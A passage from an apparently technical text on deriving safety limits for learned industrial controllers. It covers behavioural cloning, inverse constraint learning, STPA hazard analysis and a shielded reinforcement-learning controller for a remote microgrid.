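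The researchers paired each action with the aircraft's state a little earlier, because people take at least a second to respond. They could only estimate this delay, since a pilot often prepares a response before the event that calls for it. The program C4.5 then turned the records into decision trees, sequences of tests that end in an action. Each pilot's autopilot had 28 trees, one for each of four controls in each of seven stages of the flight. In one pilot's take-off tree, for example, the autopilot pulled the stick back hard if the aircraft was moving and its nose was no more than 4° above the horizon.

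The resulting autopilots flew very smoothly. Pilots' records include slips, lapses of attention and the corrections that follow. C4.5 prunes a tree by removing branches that rest on too few examples, and this removed many of the pilots' mistakes. Researchers call this the clean-up effect. In some experiments, including one with a simulated crane, the learned controller outperformed the person it had copied.

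The clean-up effect is less helpful when the aim is to find limits, because pruning doesn't distinguish slips from rare precautions. Suppose a waterworks operator has slowed the pump for ice on three nights in ten years. Those nights provide only a handful of examples, which conflict with thousands of others, so a pruned tree would probably leave them out.

Clones also often failed if the task began from a slightly different position or something disturbed it. Sammut explains that in still air, a pilot who has reached the right height and heading does nothing more, so the records contain few examples of how to recover. In 1994 Arentz added random turbulence while people flew the simulator, and the resulting clones coped with much more variation. Even so, Suc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, report that typically well below half of all clones worked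 at all.

A clone of a factory scheduler did better, perhaps because its training included disruptions. Kerr and Kibira recorded a skilled scheduler moving workers between stations in a simulation of a telephone factory, and trained decision trees on 200 shifts. Sammut reports that in 25 test shifts with random variations, the clone did at least as well as the scheduler and got more through the line than a conventional optimising program.

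Training a controller to copy an operator's actions doesn't produce a list of limits. The copy stays within a limit only while it behaves like the operator, and an engineer who wants a learned controller to find better actions needs to know which departures from the operator's behavior are dangerous.

### The container crane

Suc and Bratko tried to recover an operator's strategy as readable rules. In their task, a trolley carries a load on a rope from position 0 to position 60, while the rope lengthens from 20 to 32. The load must not be swinging when it arrives. Beginners move slowly and wait for the swing to die down, whereas a skilled operator lets the load swing ahead and then speeds up the trolley to catch it.

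The traces came from an earlier experiment in which students learned to operate a simulator with the dimensions of real cranes at the port of Koper in Slovenia. According to Sammut, half of them saw a picture of the crane, while the others saw only six numbers to bring to target values and did just as well without knowing they were operating a crane. Suc and Bratko used the traces of the fastest operator, who let the load swing widely at first and removed the swing later. Earlier clones had worked best when they copied slower, more cautious operators.

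Instead of learning which force to apply in each state, Suc and Bratko looked for the trolley speed that the operator was aiming for. A program called GoldHorn built candidate terms by multiplying the measured variables together, then used regression to find an equation that fitted the trace:

$$v_{\text{des}}=0.902+0.090X-0.0018X^2+0.050\,\Phi$$

Here $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired trolley speed, $X$ is the trolley's position and $\Phi$ is the angle of the rope. With no swing, the desired speed is 0.90 at the start, 2.03 at position 25 and −0.18 at position 60, which is close to a stop. The researchers separately learned a model of how the crane responds to forces. At each moment, the controller used that model to choose the forces that would bring the crane closest to the desired speed and rope length.

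The derivatives of the equation show how the desired speed changes:

$$\frac{\partial v_{\text{des}}}{\partial \Phi}=0.050>0,\qquad \frac{\partial v_{\text{des}}}{\partial X}=0.090-0.0036X$$

The second derivative is positive up to position 25 and negative after it. (Suc and Bratko give 25.62, presumably because they used unrounded coefficients.) They then kept only the signs, which gave two qualitative constraints. The desired speed must increase as the rope angle increases. It must also increase with position up to some midpoint and decrease after it. The first constraint damps the swing, which was the main difficulty for everyone except the fastest operator.

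To test whether the signs were enough, Suc and Bratko built many controllers that obeyed them but otherwise differed. Some used random curves that sloped the right way. Others used simple curves whose parameters also had to meet requirements such as reaching top speed at the midpoint.

| Controllers | Number tested | Finished within 180 seconds | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random curves | 90 | 75 | not given |
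| Simple curves | 120 | 100 | 84 seconds |
| Simple curves that also had to travel fast when far from the goal | 180 | 180 | 48 seconds |

The best controller took 38 seconds, compared with 51 for the fastest human run. The controllers were also much less brittle than decision trees. When the researchers moved the starting point or began with the rope at an angle, 162 of 180 runs succeeded, the same rate as from the normal start.

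The crane study is good evidence that a program can extract a short, readable strategy from someone's actions. It is much weaker evidence about unwritten limits, because the two rules describe a good way to move a load and don't mark where danger begins. The researchers supplied the greatest permitted rope angle and trolley speed themselves. The study also doesn't show that an interview would have failed to produce the same two rules. (A later section covers a pole-balancing experiment that tested whether skilled people could program what they did.)

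### Learning from what operators avoid

Inverse constraint learning starts with the options that an expert did not take. If an option was more rewarding than the expert's choice and a skilled operator never took it, something may have ruled it out. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that experts usually choose rewarding options but sometimes choose worse ones:

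$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)}{\sum_{\xi'}e^{\beta R(\xi')}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi')}$$

Here $\xi$ is a complete run of states and actions, $R(\xi)$ is its reward, and $C$ is a set of constraints. The term $\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$ equals 1 if the constraints allow the run and 0 if they forbid it. The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the expert picks the best option. The method searches for constraints that make the expert's actual behaviour likely.

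Suppose an operator can take three routes with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and always takes the second. Let $\beta=1$. The routes have weights of $e^3=20.1$, $e^2=7.4$ and $e^1=2.7$, so if no route is forbidden, the probability of the second is $7.4/30.2=0.24$. The probability rises to $7.4/10.1=0.73$ if the first route is forbidden, and to 1 if the third is forbidden too.

A program that only maximised this probability would therefore forbid everything the operator had not done. One remedy, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, is to subtract a penalty for each constraint:

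$$\text{score}(C)=\log P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)-\alpha\,|C|$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded runs, $|C|$ is the number of constraints, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each one. If the operator took the second route ten times, the scores are:

| Forbidden routes | Probability of the second route | Score with no penalty | Score if α = 5 | Score if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | −14.1 | −14.1 | −14.1 |
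| First | 0.73 | −3.1 | −8.1 | −5.1 |
| First and third | 1 | 0 | −10.0 | −4.0 |

A penalty of 5 forbids only the first route, which seems right because the operator had little reason to take the third. A penalty of 2 forbids the third as well. The result also depends on how skilled we assume the operator is. If $\beta=3$, forbidding the first route raises the probability of the second to 0.95, so another constraint could improve the fit only slightly.

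Scobee and Sastry used a different safeguard. Their program starts with no constraints, adds the one that explains the most behaviour that was expected but not seen, and repeats until the next addition would improve the match between predicted and actual behaviour by less than a set amount. They tested it on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. They first recorded people crossing the empty room to learn what people wanted when nothing was in the way. The program correctly found an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and forbade three clear squares. In a simulated grid, false constraints were common when the program had fewer than ten runs to learn from and a loose stopping rule.

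### What safe traces leave open

In the same simulated grid, the program missed a real constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so nobody had a reason to move that way, and the absence of such moves was no evidence of a ban. Plants probably have many limits like this. If a pump's dangerous speed has always been expensive too, the cost is enough to explain why operators avoid it, and their traces give no evidence of the danger. If electricity prices change and that speed is no longer expensive, a learned controller may choose it.

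Skilled operators also keep a margin below the true limit. If a tank's temperature has never exceeded 78 °C in the traces, its true limit could be 79 °C or 95 °C, and more years of safe operation won't narrow the range. A constraint at 78 °C would be safe but might waste much of the tank's capacity. Cases where an operator overrides a controller, covered in a later section, give better evidence of where the limit is.

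The calculation also depends on what the operator was trying to achieve. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, and that researchers therefore usually assume they know the reward. That is a large assumption in a plant, where an operator who never runs a pump fast at night may be protecting the pump, saving electricity or avoiding complaints from the neighbours. If the reward includes only water delivered, all three reasons produce the same inferred limit.

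Scobee and Sastry's method accepts a constraint only if every recorded run obeys it, so a single mistake by an operator can keep a real limit out of the results. An engineer would first have to find and discard the bad runs, which requires some knowledge of the limit.

If operators slow a pump because of a sound that no instrument records, a program learning from their actions has to link the change to some other variable or treat it as noise. The program may also learn from actions based on outdated plans, as some were in Bainbridge's steelworks study.

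### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even perfect traces are ambiguous. Suppose a tank overflows at 5 metres. With the inlet valve fully open, the water rises 0.1 metres a minute, and the valve takes four minutes to close at a steady rate. While it closes, the level rises another $0.1\times 4/2=0.2$ metres. If the level passes 4.8 metres with the valve fully open, the tank will overflow whatever the operator does next.

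A skilled operator closes the valve before failure becomes unavoidable, so safe traces contain no states with an open valve and a level above 4.8 metres. A program that looks for avoided states will forbid all of them, including an open valve at 4.9 metres, where nothing has gone wrong yet. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens in general. A backward reachable tube is control engineers' name for the set of states from which failure is unavoidable.

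The proof first compares two experts. One avoids only failure, and the other also avoids every state that must lead to failure. Both have the same best strategies, because anyone who enters such a state will fail later. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show which rule an expert was following.

Next, the proof compares how often an expert visits each state with how often a learner with no constraints would:

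$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the frequency of visits to state $s$. The learner visits every state, so $\hat c(s)$ is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert visits every safe state, the infinite values mark exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable. Plant operators leave many safe states unvisited, so in practice the forbidden region will also include those states.

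Qadri and colleagues checked the result with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. They trained controllers that knew where the obstacle was, and collected about 200 demonstrations for each of two versions of the car. One could change speed and turn sharply, and the other was sluggish. For the agile car, the forbidden region nearly matched the obstacle. For the sluggish car, it was larger and resembled the set of doomed states that they had calculated separately. Earlier studies commonly used agile systems, which hid the difference.

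This limit works for a shield on the same equipment. A shield that acted only when the tank reached 5 metres would be too late, so it needs the 4.8 metre limit when the valve is fully open. The limit may not suit other equipment. For example, if a second tank has a valve that closes in one minute, and its level rises by only 0.05 metres during closing, the corresponding limit is 4.95 metres. Using the old limit there would waste 0.15 metres of storage.

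In the other direction, from a fast system to a slower one, the effect depends on how the controller uses the constraint. Qadri and colleagues show that a limit learned on a very agile system can transfer to a slower one without making it too cautious. A controller that plans ahead will start closing the slow valve earlier, but a simple shield that only compares the present state with the 4.95-metre limit would act too late to prevent an overflow. The same could happen on a single tank as its valve wears and closes more slowly, because a limit inferred from old traces would gradually become too loose.

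An engineer should therefore record the overflow height and the valve's closing time separately, not just the 4.8 metres. Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the true failure point from behaviour by learning a constraint on each of several systems that respond differently, then forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. The two valves would give 4.95 metres, which is closer to 5 but still below it. Research on inferring rewards is further along. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that demonstrations on just two sufficiently different systems can identify the reward an expert was pursuing, and gives a method for choosing those systems. A utility with several similar pumps of different ages may already have suitable records.

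### Learning limits without unsafe data

A program can draw a boundary more easily if it has examples from both sides, but collecting unsafe examples on a real plant could damage it. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a paper on robot control, creates them in simulation. Its program tries random actions and keeps the runs that score better than the expert's on the task's objective. If the expert's run was the best one allowed, every run that scores better must break a constraint. The program then searches for a constraint that the expert always obeys and that each of these runs breaks at least once.

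*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) extended the idea to machines whose equations are unknown. The program first learns from the expert's traces how the machine responds. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions over a short period and predicts the results. It also estimates the reward after that period, because a change can raise the reward briefly and then leave the machine in a bad position. If the changed run's total reward is still higher than the expert's, the program treats the run as unsafe and uses it to train a neural network that represents the constraint.

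Zhang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated mazes, where they could compare the learned limits with the real ones. They divided the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions by the total area the two regions covered, so a perfect match would score 1. Their method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for an earlier method that also had access to possibly unsafe runs. In five simulated robot tasks, it cut violations by 34.6 to 96.8 per cent compared with the earlier method. On the task with the largest reduction, the robot broke the constraint on 2.8 steps out of 1,000 instead of 87.5.

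They also tested an easier problem, in which the program was given the form of the constraint and had to find only one number from a single expert run. It recovered a quadcopter's limit of 64 exactly, and estimated −2.98 for a true limit of −3 on another robot. On a third robot, where the expert's run was further from optimal, it estimated −2.05 for a true limit of −3. An engineer could use control traces in the same way after an interview. The waterworks operator's account of ice on the screen supplied the variables for a constraint but left two thresholds blank, and traces might help fill them in if operators had worked close enough to the limit.

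The weak point is the assumption that experts are optimal. At ENEOS Materials, a program that made this assumption would have marked the learned controller's steam-saving valve movements as unsafe, because they cost less than what the operators had been doing. Zhang and colleagues list two further limitations that would matter in a plant. The method needs a known reward, and its predictions depend on a learned model in states that the demonstrations don't cover.

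### Using inferred limits in a shield

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, went on to build a shield from inferred limits. Their program uses the inferred constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe. It then trains a function $B$ that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. When a controller proposes an action, the shield chooses the nearest action that satisfies:

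$$\dot B+\kappa(B)\ge 0$$

Here $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ would change, and $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. If $\kappa(B)=0.5B$ and $B$ is 2, then $B$ can fall by at most 1 per second. When $B$ reaches 0, it cannot fall any further, so the shield slows the machine as it approaches the limit instead of stopping it abruptly.

Yang and Sibai compared this shield with one trained on correct labels:

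| Simulated system | Collisions with inferred labels | Collisions with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot moving on a flat surface | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% |

The inferred labels worked about as well as the correct ones on the two simplest systems, but much worse on the quadrotor, whose state has six variables. A slower training procedure reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3 per cent. The method requires the machine's equations of motion and an ordinary controller that performs the task without regard to safety. In the first task, the program marked distant, empty space as unsafe because the demonstrations had stayed near the obstacle.

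These failure rates are too high for most plants. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that process plants typically need controllers to meet their constraints at every step, during training as well as in use. These are hard constraints, as defined earlier, so an inferred constraint that usually works can't serve as one without other evidence that it is right.

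### Human demonstrators and plant records

Yang and Sibai, and Qadri and colleagues, used expert demonstrations generated by computers. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded people steering simulated robots from a keyboard, with 40 runs for each of four tasks, and used the recordings to train several programs. They compared the programs by their safety cost, which increases when a robot breaks a rule such as staying out of a hazardous area. SafeQIL is their own method, and VICRL is an earlier way to infer constraints.

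| Task | People | Trained only for reward | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 0 | 49.2 | 63.0 | 34.2 |
| Circle within a boundary | 0 | 392.2 | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| Press buttons | 0 | 299.3 | 34.7 | 70.1 |
| Push an object | 0 | 245.4 | 55.8 | 57.2 |

People never broke the rules, but every program did. On the first task, VICRL did worse than a program that had no information about safety. So did the method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) in one of the two settings the researchers tried. VICRL broke the rules less than SafeQIL on the other three tasks, but it largely failed to complete the last two. SafeQIL also scored far below people on those two. It learns to favour states that resemble the demonstrations and doesn't produce an explicit constraint, so an engineer can't read the limit or ask an operator whether it makes sense.

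Better demonstrations might help more than a better algorithm. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) developed a program that chooses the starting points and goals from which a demonstration would reveal most about an uncertain limit (*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*). In simulations and on a real robot arm, it inferred constraints more accurately than a program that chose at random. A waterworks could similarly ask operators to handle selected situations in a simulator, if the simulator reproduced the hazard.

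None of these experiments from 2025 and 2026 used control traces from a power station, grid, waterworks or process plant, and none used professional operators. But as early as 1986, Leech applied machine learning to records from a plant that turned uranium hexafluoride gas into fuel pellets, a process that, he reported, no expert fully understood. Sammut describes how a program built a decision tree from measurements taken during normal production. One branch predicted a very low yield when two measured variables were both below particular values. Further trees showed which control settings would keep the important variables in the right range, and the plant's yield improved significantly.

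Leech's program could find those thresholds because normal production had included both good and bad yields. Plants have far fewer records of burst pipes and wrecked pumps. For these hazards, an inferred limit may be most useful as a prompt for questions in the next interview. An engineer could show operators that they had never held a pump at 1,200 revolutions a minute, even though it was the cheapest speed, and ask why.

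## Deriving limits from the plant and its hazards

An engineer who suspects that a pump vibrates at 1,200 revolutions a minute can check by attaching a vibration sensor and running the pump briefly at each speed, without an interview or ten years of control traces. Process-safety engineers would take all of a controller's binding limits from evidence about the plant: physical laws, equipment ratings, published standards and a systematic search for ways to cause harm. Operators still help, because they know where to look and can spot mistakes in the result. But an operator's word is only a reason to investigate a limit, and the limit binds the controller only if the investigation supports it.

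### Work domain analysis

Work domain analysis describes a plant's purposes, physical laws and equipment without describing how anyone operates it. Kim Vicente, who built on Jens Rasmussen's work, compared this kind of description to a map. Directions stop being useful when a road is closed, but a driver with a map can find another way. An account of what operators usually do has the same weakness as directions, because a learned controller may act in ways that no operator has tried.

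Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, set out five levels of description. At the waterworks in the earlier example, where a pump draws river water from a well behind a screen, they might look like this:

| Level | Entry for the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Supply the town with water |
| Values and priority measures | Water in storage, energy used, wear on equipment |
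| Purpose-related functions | Drawing water from the river, storing it |
| Object-related processes | Flow through the screen, pumping |
| Physical objects | Screen, well, pump, storage tank |

Each level gives the reason for the one below it and relies on that level for its means. Analysts can also break an entry into parts, such as a pump's motor and seals. Every level has limits of its own. The town needs a certain amount of water, and the pump draws in air if the well gets too low. An engineer can calculate a constraint from the second of these facts without knowing how any operator has dealt with ice. The water level $h$ in the well obeys:

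$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt}=Q_{\text{in}}-Q_{\text{out}}$$

Here $A$ is the area of the well, $Q_{\text{in}}$ is the flow through the screen and $Q_{\text{out}}$ is the flow through the pump. Suppose the well covers 20 square metres, the pump removes 0.15 cubic metres a second, and a partly blocked screen lets in only 0.10. The level falls by $0.05/20=0.0025$ metres a second, or 0.15 metres a minute. If the pump takes two minutes to slow down, the controller must begin slowing it while the water is still 0.3 metres above the lowest safe level, $h_{\min}$. In general, with $\tau$ as the time the pump needs:

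$$h-h_{\min}\ \ge\ \tau\,\frac{Q_{\text{out}}-Q_{\text{in}}}{A}$$

This constraint protects the pump whether ice, weed or a plastic sheet blocks the screen, whereas the constraint from the operator's interview applied only near freezing. The interview is still useful because an operator who recognises ice can act well before the level becomes critical.

The method leaves analysts a lot of freedom. Vicente thought a work domain model should leave out activity, but Naikar and colleagues point out that many of the examples by Rasmussen and his co-authors seem to include it. Analysts also define the levels differently, so two of them could produce different lists of limits for the same plant. Most of the studies up to 2005 used the wider framework to design displays, so they are weak evidence that the method finds every limit a controller needs. The procedure that Naikar and colleagues recommend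 still relies on operators, because analysts revise their draft description after field observations, walkthroughs and interviews.

### From an unsafe command to a constraint

Engineers use hazard analysis to find which commands could cause harm, because a description of the plant doesn't show this. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is well suited to software because it covers accidents in which every component works as designed. In a batch reactor, for example, a control program might open the catalyst valve before the cooling-water valve. The reactor can then overheat even though neither valve has failed.

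The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, such as injury or a loss of power generation, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss in the worst environmental conditions. A release of radioactive material is therefore a hazard even when the wind blows away from nearby cities, since engineers can control the release but not the wind. The second step is to draw the plant's control loops, and the third is to examine each command in them. Finally, engineers work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why the plant might fail to carry out a safe one.

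Most of the constraints come from examining the commands. Thomas (2019), in *STPA Introduction*, lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe and shows how to turn them into statements of what the controller shall or shall not do. Applied to the waterworks, they give:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The controller keeps the pump at full speed as the well nears its lowest safe level | It must slow the pump in that condition |
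| Given in the wrong conditions | It speeds up the pump because flow is below target, although the well is falling | It must not speed up the pump in that condition |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It closes one intake before opening the other | It must open the second intake first |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It keeps the pump slow until the town's storage tank is empty | It must restore the supply before the tank reaches its minimum |

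Looking for missing commands leads directly to the requirement to slow the pump, which the draft from the ice interview lacked. The table also shows that on a long, cold night the controller may face conflicting requirements to slow the pump to protect it and to speed it up to refill the tank. The operator had already given a solution in one of her what-if answers, which was to open the second intake before slowing the pump.

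Even a controller that obeyed all four constraints could empty the well if ice jammed the level sensor and the reading stayed constant. Engineers should find this problem when they look for the causes of unsafe commands, and might then require a second sensor. The handbook also tells them to link each hazard to the losses it could cause, so a later engineer can see the reason for a constraint.

The four categories help engineers consider every command, but someone still has to know that the screen can block. STPA doesn't supply thresholds either. Those have to come from calculations, equipment ratings or tests.

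### How a shield enforces the limits

Once engineers have the constraints, they can build them into a shield. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) explains that engineers compute a shield in advance from the safety requirements and a simplified model of the plant. The shield leaves safe actions alone and interferes with the others as little as possible. One common design, which Yang and Sibai also used, chooses the nearest permitted action:

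$$a'_t=\arg\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s_t)}\lVert a-a_t\rVert$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the controller proposes in state $s_t$, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$ is the set of safe actions in that state, and $a'_t$ is the action the shield sends to the plant. If the controller proposes 480 kW for a generator with a 400 kW limit, the shield sends 400 kW.

Whether an action is safe depends partly on what happens next. Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, designed a shield for a microgrid, a small local power system, that might suddenly lose its connection to the main grid. They worked backwards with a model to find the states from which the microgrid could cope, and the shield replaced any action that would take it out of those states. Qadri and colleagues had shown that safe demonstrations don't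 separate this kind of boundary from the failure itself. Calculating the boundary from a model keeps the two separate, so engineers can recalculate it when the equipment changes.

### A microgrid with two generators

Shields become difficult to design and check as the number of constraints grows. To address this, *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) divides the shield into small parts. Several of the researchers work at the research institute of Hydro-Québec, the utility that supplies Quebec's remote communities.

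They simulated an off-grid village using a year of real demand and wind data from remote microgrids. The village needs between 180 and 540 kW. A wind turbine supplies up to 400 kW, and two fuel generators and a 672 kWh battery make up the difference. Once a minute, the learned controller decides whether to start or stop a generator and how fast to charge or discharge the battery. It earns more reward for using less fuel and wearing out the battery less.

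The battery must stay between 10 and 90 per cent charged, although the shield can let it fall to 5 per cent in an emergency. A generator produces 100 kW while it warms up for three minutes, and nothing while it cools down for five. Once on, it must run for at least 30 minutes. Outside warm-up and cool-down, it has to produce between 120 and 400 kW, with another 40 kW for emergencies.

Each generator's average output over its last 48 hours of operation must also stay at or below 280 kW (70 per cent of 400 kW). A generator that has run at 400 kW for 24 hours can therefore average no more than 160 kW for the next 24. A shield that checked only present output could not enforce this limit, so the software has to keep a record of output over those 48 hours.

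### Controllers inside controllers

Each device has its own shielded controller unit, which contains a digital twin (a software model that tracks the device's state and predicts its response) and a program that corrects commands before they reach the device. A larger unit contains the two generator units. It starts the generators in a fixed order and runs them at the same percentage of their capacity. The largest unit contains all the others and keeps total generation equal to demand.

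A constraint belongs in the smallest unit that contains all the devices it concerns. For example, a generator's minimum run time goes in the unit for that generator, and the start order for a pair of generators goes in the unit that contains both. Engineers can then check a few rules at a time.

Suppose the village needs 540 kW, the wind supplies 50 kW, one generator is running, and the learned controller commands the battery to stay idle. The largest unit uses the wind first and then raises the generator to 400 kW, which leaves a shortage of 90 kW. It overrides the controller's command and discharges the battery at 90 kW. If the battery can supply only 60 kW, the unit raises the generator to 430 kW, using part of its emergency reserve.

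It may not be possible to reach 400 kW, because the generator's own unit might have reduced its output to meet the 48-hour limit. The largest unit therefore has to simulate the responses of both the smaller units and the machines. The number of nested models grows as engineers add levels, but with three levels, each decision still took less than 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor.

### Looking nine minutes ahead

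A command that is harmless now can cause a blackout a few minutes later. If the only running generator stops, it has to cool down for five minutes and warm up for three before it can supply full power again. The start order prevents the other generator from supplying power in the meantime.

Before it accepts a decision about the generators, the shield simulates the next nine minutes. It applies the proposed command in the first minute and then tries to start generators in each of the other eight. In the worst-case simulation, the emergency reserves are available, but demand rises towards its historical maximum and wind falls towards its historical minimum, both at the fastest rates on record, while the learned controller discharges the battery as fast as possible. A second simulation holds demand and wind constant but doesn't allow any use of the reserves, so that the shield doesn't rely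 on them. If either simulation shows a shortage, the shield makes the smallest change to the command that avoids it. It might replace "stop" with "no change", or with "start" if necessary.

A simplified calculation shows how this depends on the battery. Suppose that without the generator, the battery would have to supply an average of 450 kW for eight minutes, or 60 kWh. At 15 per cent charge, the battery holds 67 kWh above the 5 per cent emergency level and can deliver about 64 kWh after losses, so the generator can stop. At 14 per cent it can deliver only 57 kWh, so the generator has to stay on.

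The learned controller receives forecasts of demand and wind for the next seven and a half hours. The shield doesn't use them, so a bad forecast can waste fuel but can't cause the shield to approve an unsafe command.

### Fuel savings and the comparison with penalties

Nekoei and colleagues compared their controller with rules that industry already uses. The rules keep one generator on at all times and start the other when the first has been above 90 per cent of its available power for five minutes. They charge the battery only with spare wind power until it reaches 90 per cent, then discharge it to 10 per cent. Over 100 simulated test days, the learned controller used 24 per cent less fuel than the rules, with similar battery wear, and broke no constraints. Random commands performed poorly even with the shield, so the shield alone didn't produce the savings.

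The researchers also trained controllers with penalties for breaking constraints. In the more sophisticated version, the penalty $\lambda$ changed after each simulated day:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\bar c-d)\big)$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average violation that day, $d$ is the amount the designers allow, and $\eta$ controls how quickly the penalty changes. If $\lambda=2$, $\eta=0.1$, $\bar c=5$ and $d=0$, the penalty $\lambda$ increases from 2 to 2.5. This controller learned to avoid shortages but used more fuel than the shielded one. A controller with a fixed penalty also used more fuel and still had occasional shortages.

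The penalties seem to have made the controllers too cautious. Controllers trained with a fixed penalty kept the generators on for longer, which reduced the chance of a shortage. Controllers trained with the shield did the same if they were penalised each time it corrected them. Training with the shield and no penalty gave the best results. Here, adding a penalty to the hard constraint only wasted fuel, though an engineer might add one as an extra precaution.

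The shield had a large advantage because its digital twins matched the simulated machines exactly. The absence of violations is good evidence that the researchers programmed the constraints correctly, but much weaker evidence about how the shield would handle a real generator that takes four minutes to warm up. The model of battery wear also used borrowed values in arbitrary units, which Nekoei and colleagues say engineers should calibrate on a real battery before deployment. The test days came from February to November, excluding December and January, when a cold region is likely to need the most power.

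### Where the constraints came from

The constraints look alike in the software, but they have very different origins:

| Constraint | Origin |
|---|---|
| Generator power range, warm-up, cool-down and minimum run time | Device ratings and maintenance needs |
| Battery charge range | Device limits and the battery's protection system |
| 48-hour average load | ISO 8528-1, an international standard for generating sets |
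| Generation equal to demand | Physics and the purpose of the microgrid |
| Generator start order | Compatibility with the existing control system |
| Equal loading of running generators | Operating practice |
| Wind before fuel | Operating policy |

An engineer with no operating experience could find many of these limits in documents. The maximum power is on the generator's data sheet, and the engineer should be able to find the 48-hour limit by searching for standards. The minimum of 120 kW is less obvious to someone who doesn't know diesel engines. It is 30 per cent of the generator's nominal power, and long periods below roughly that load can leave unburnt fuel in the exhaust and damage the cylinder walls. This is common knowledge among diesel engineers, so nobody would need to get it from the operators of a particular plant.

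The start order is the constraint an outsider is most likely to miss. Nothing in the physics prevents either generator from starting first, and a learned controller might alternate them to share the wear. Hassani and Lambert (2024), in *Optimisation en temps réel des batteries pour les microréseaux éloignés*, explain that the plant's existing automation must be able to switch off the optimiser and take back control if something goes wrong. Staff enter the generators' priorities into that automation by hand, and the optimiser can't change them. A hazard analysis could find this constraint, but only if the engineers included the handover in their diagram and knew how staff set the priorities. The knowledge is local rather than tacit. Anyone who runs the plant could explain it, but an engineer has to know to ask.

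Nekoei and colleagues say the limits on the battery's charge prevent damage, while Hassani and Lambert say the limits keep the battery's protection system from restricting it when it runs at its full rated current. At lower currents, the battery can use more of its capacity before the protection system acts. Engineers could therefore widen the allowed range whenever the battery is charging or discharging slowly, unless the limits also prevent damage.

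A written standard doesn't settle how strictly to enforce a limit either. Nekoei and colleagues treat the 70 per cent average as a hard constraint, whereas Hassani and Lambert let the generators exceed it with a penalty. There is less reason to make equal loading binding. In *Diesel genset optimization in remote microgrids* (Lambert and Hassani, 2023), the alternative was a baseload strategy, in which some generators run at a steady output while others follow demand. Its savings were negligible compared with the extra complexity. Equal loading is therefore a sensible convention that engineers could drop if a better controller made the alternative worthwhile.

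As a precaution, the industry rules also require one generator to stay on at all times, but the shield does not. At its minimum output, a generator burns $0.25\times120+10=40$ litres an hour, or 960 litres a day. The learned controller can switch both generators off, which probably accounts for some of the 24 per cent saving. Hassani and Lambert note that generators may have to stay on to keep voltage and frequency stable, although a battery can do this instead. The shield checks the power balance once a minute but has no constraint on voltage or frequency. Before copying this design, an engineer should ask operators whether keeping one generator on is an old habit or protects the grid from something the simulation omits.

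### What plant models omit

Critics of this approach argue that the model differs from the plant that operators run. Models tend to leave out ageing, differences between machines of the same design, and signs that no sensor records, such as the relay clicks that Rasmussen's operators used.

Particle accelerators provide a good example because their physics is so well understood. At Jefferson Lab in Virginia, operators set the field strength in a series of cavities that accelerate electrons. Colen, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator*, trained controllers on a simulation of this machine. The energy the electrons gain and the rate of faults that shut the machine down are:

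$$E=\sum_i G_i\ell_i,\qquad T=\sum_i \exp\big[A+B_i(G_i-F_i)\big]$$

Here $G_i$ is the field strength in cavity $i$ and $\ell_i$ is the cavity's length, so an engineer could calculate the energy $E$ from the design drawings. The fault rate $T$ also depends on $A$, $B_i$ and $F_i$, which other researchers had to estimate from the machine's records. Suppose two cavities of the same design both have $B_i=2$, but $F_i$ is 2 units higher for one. At the same field strength, that cavity will cause about $e^4\approx55$ times fewer faults, but an engineer couldn't identify it from the drawings.

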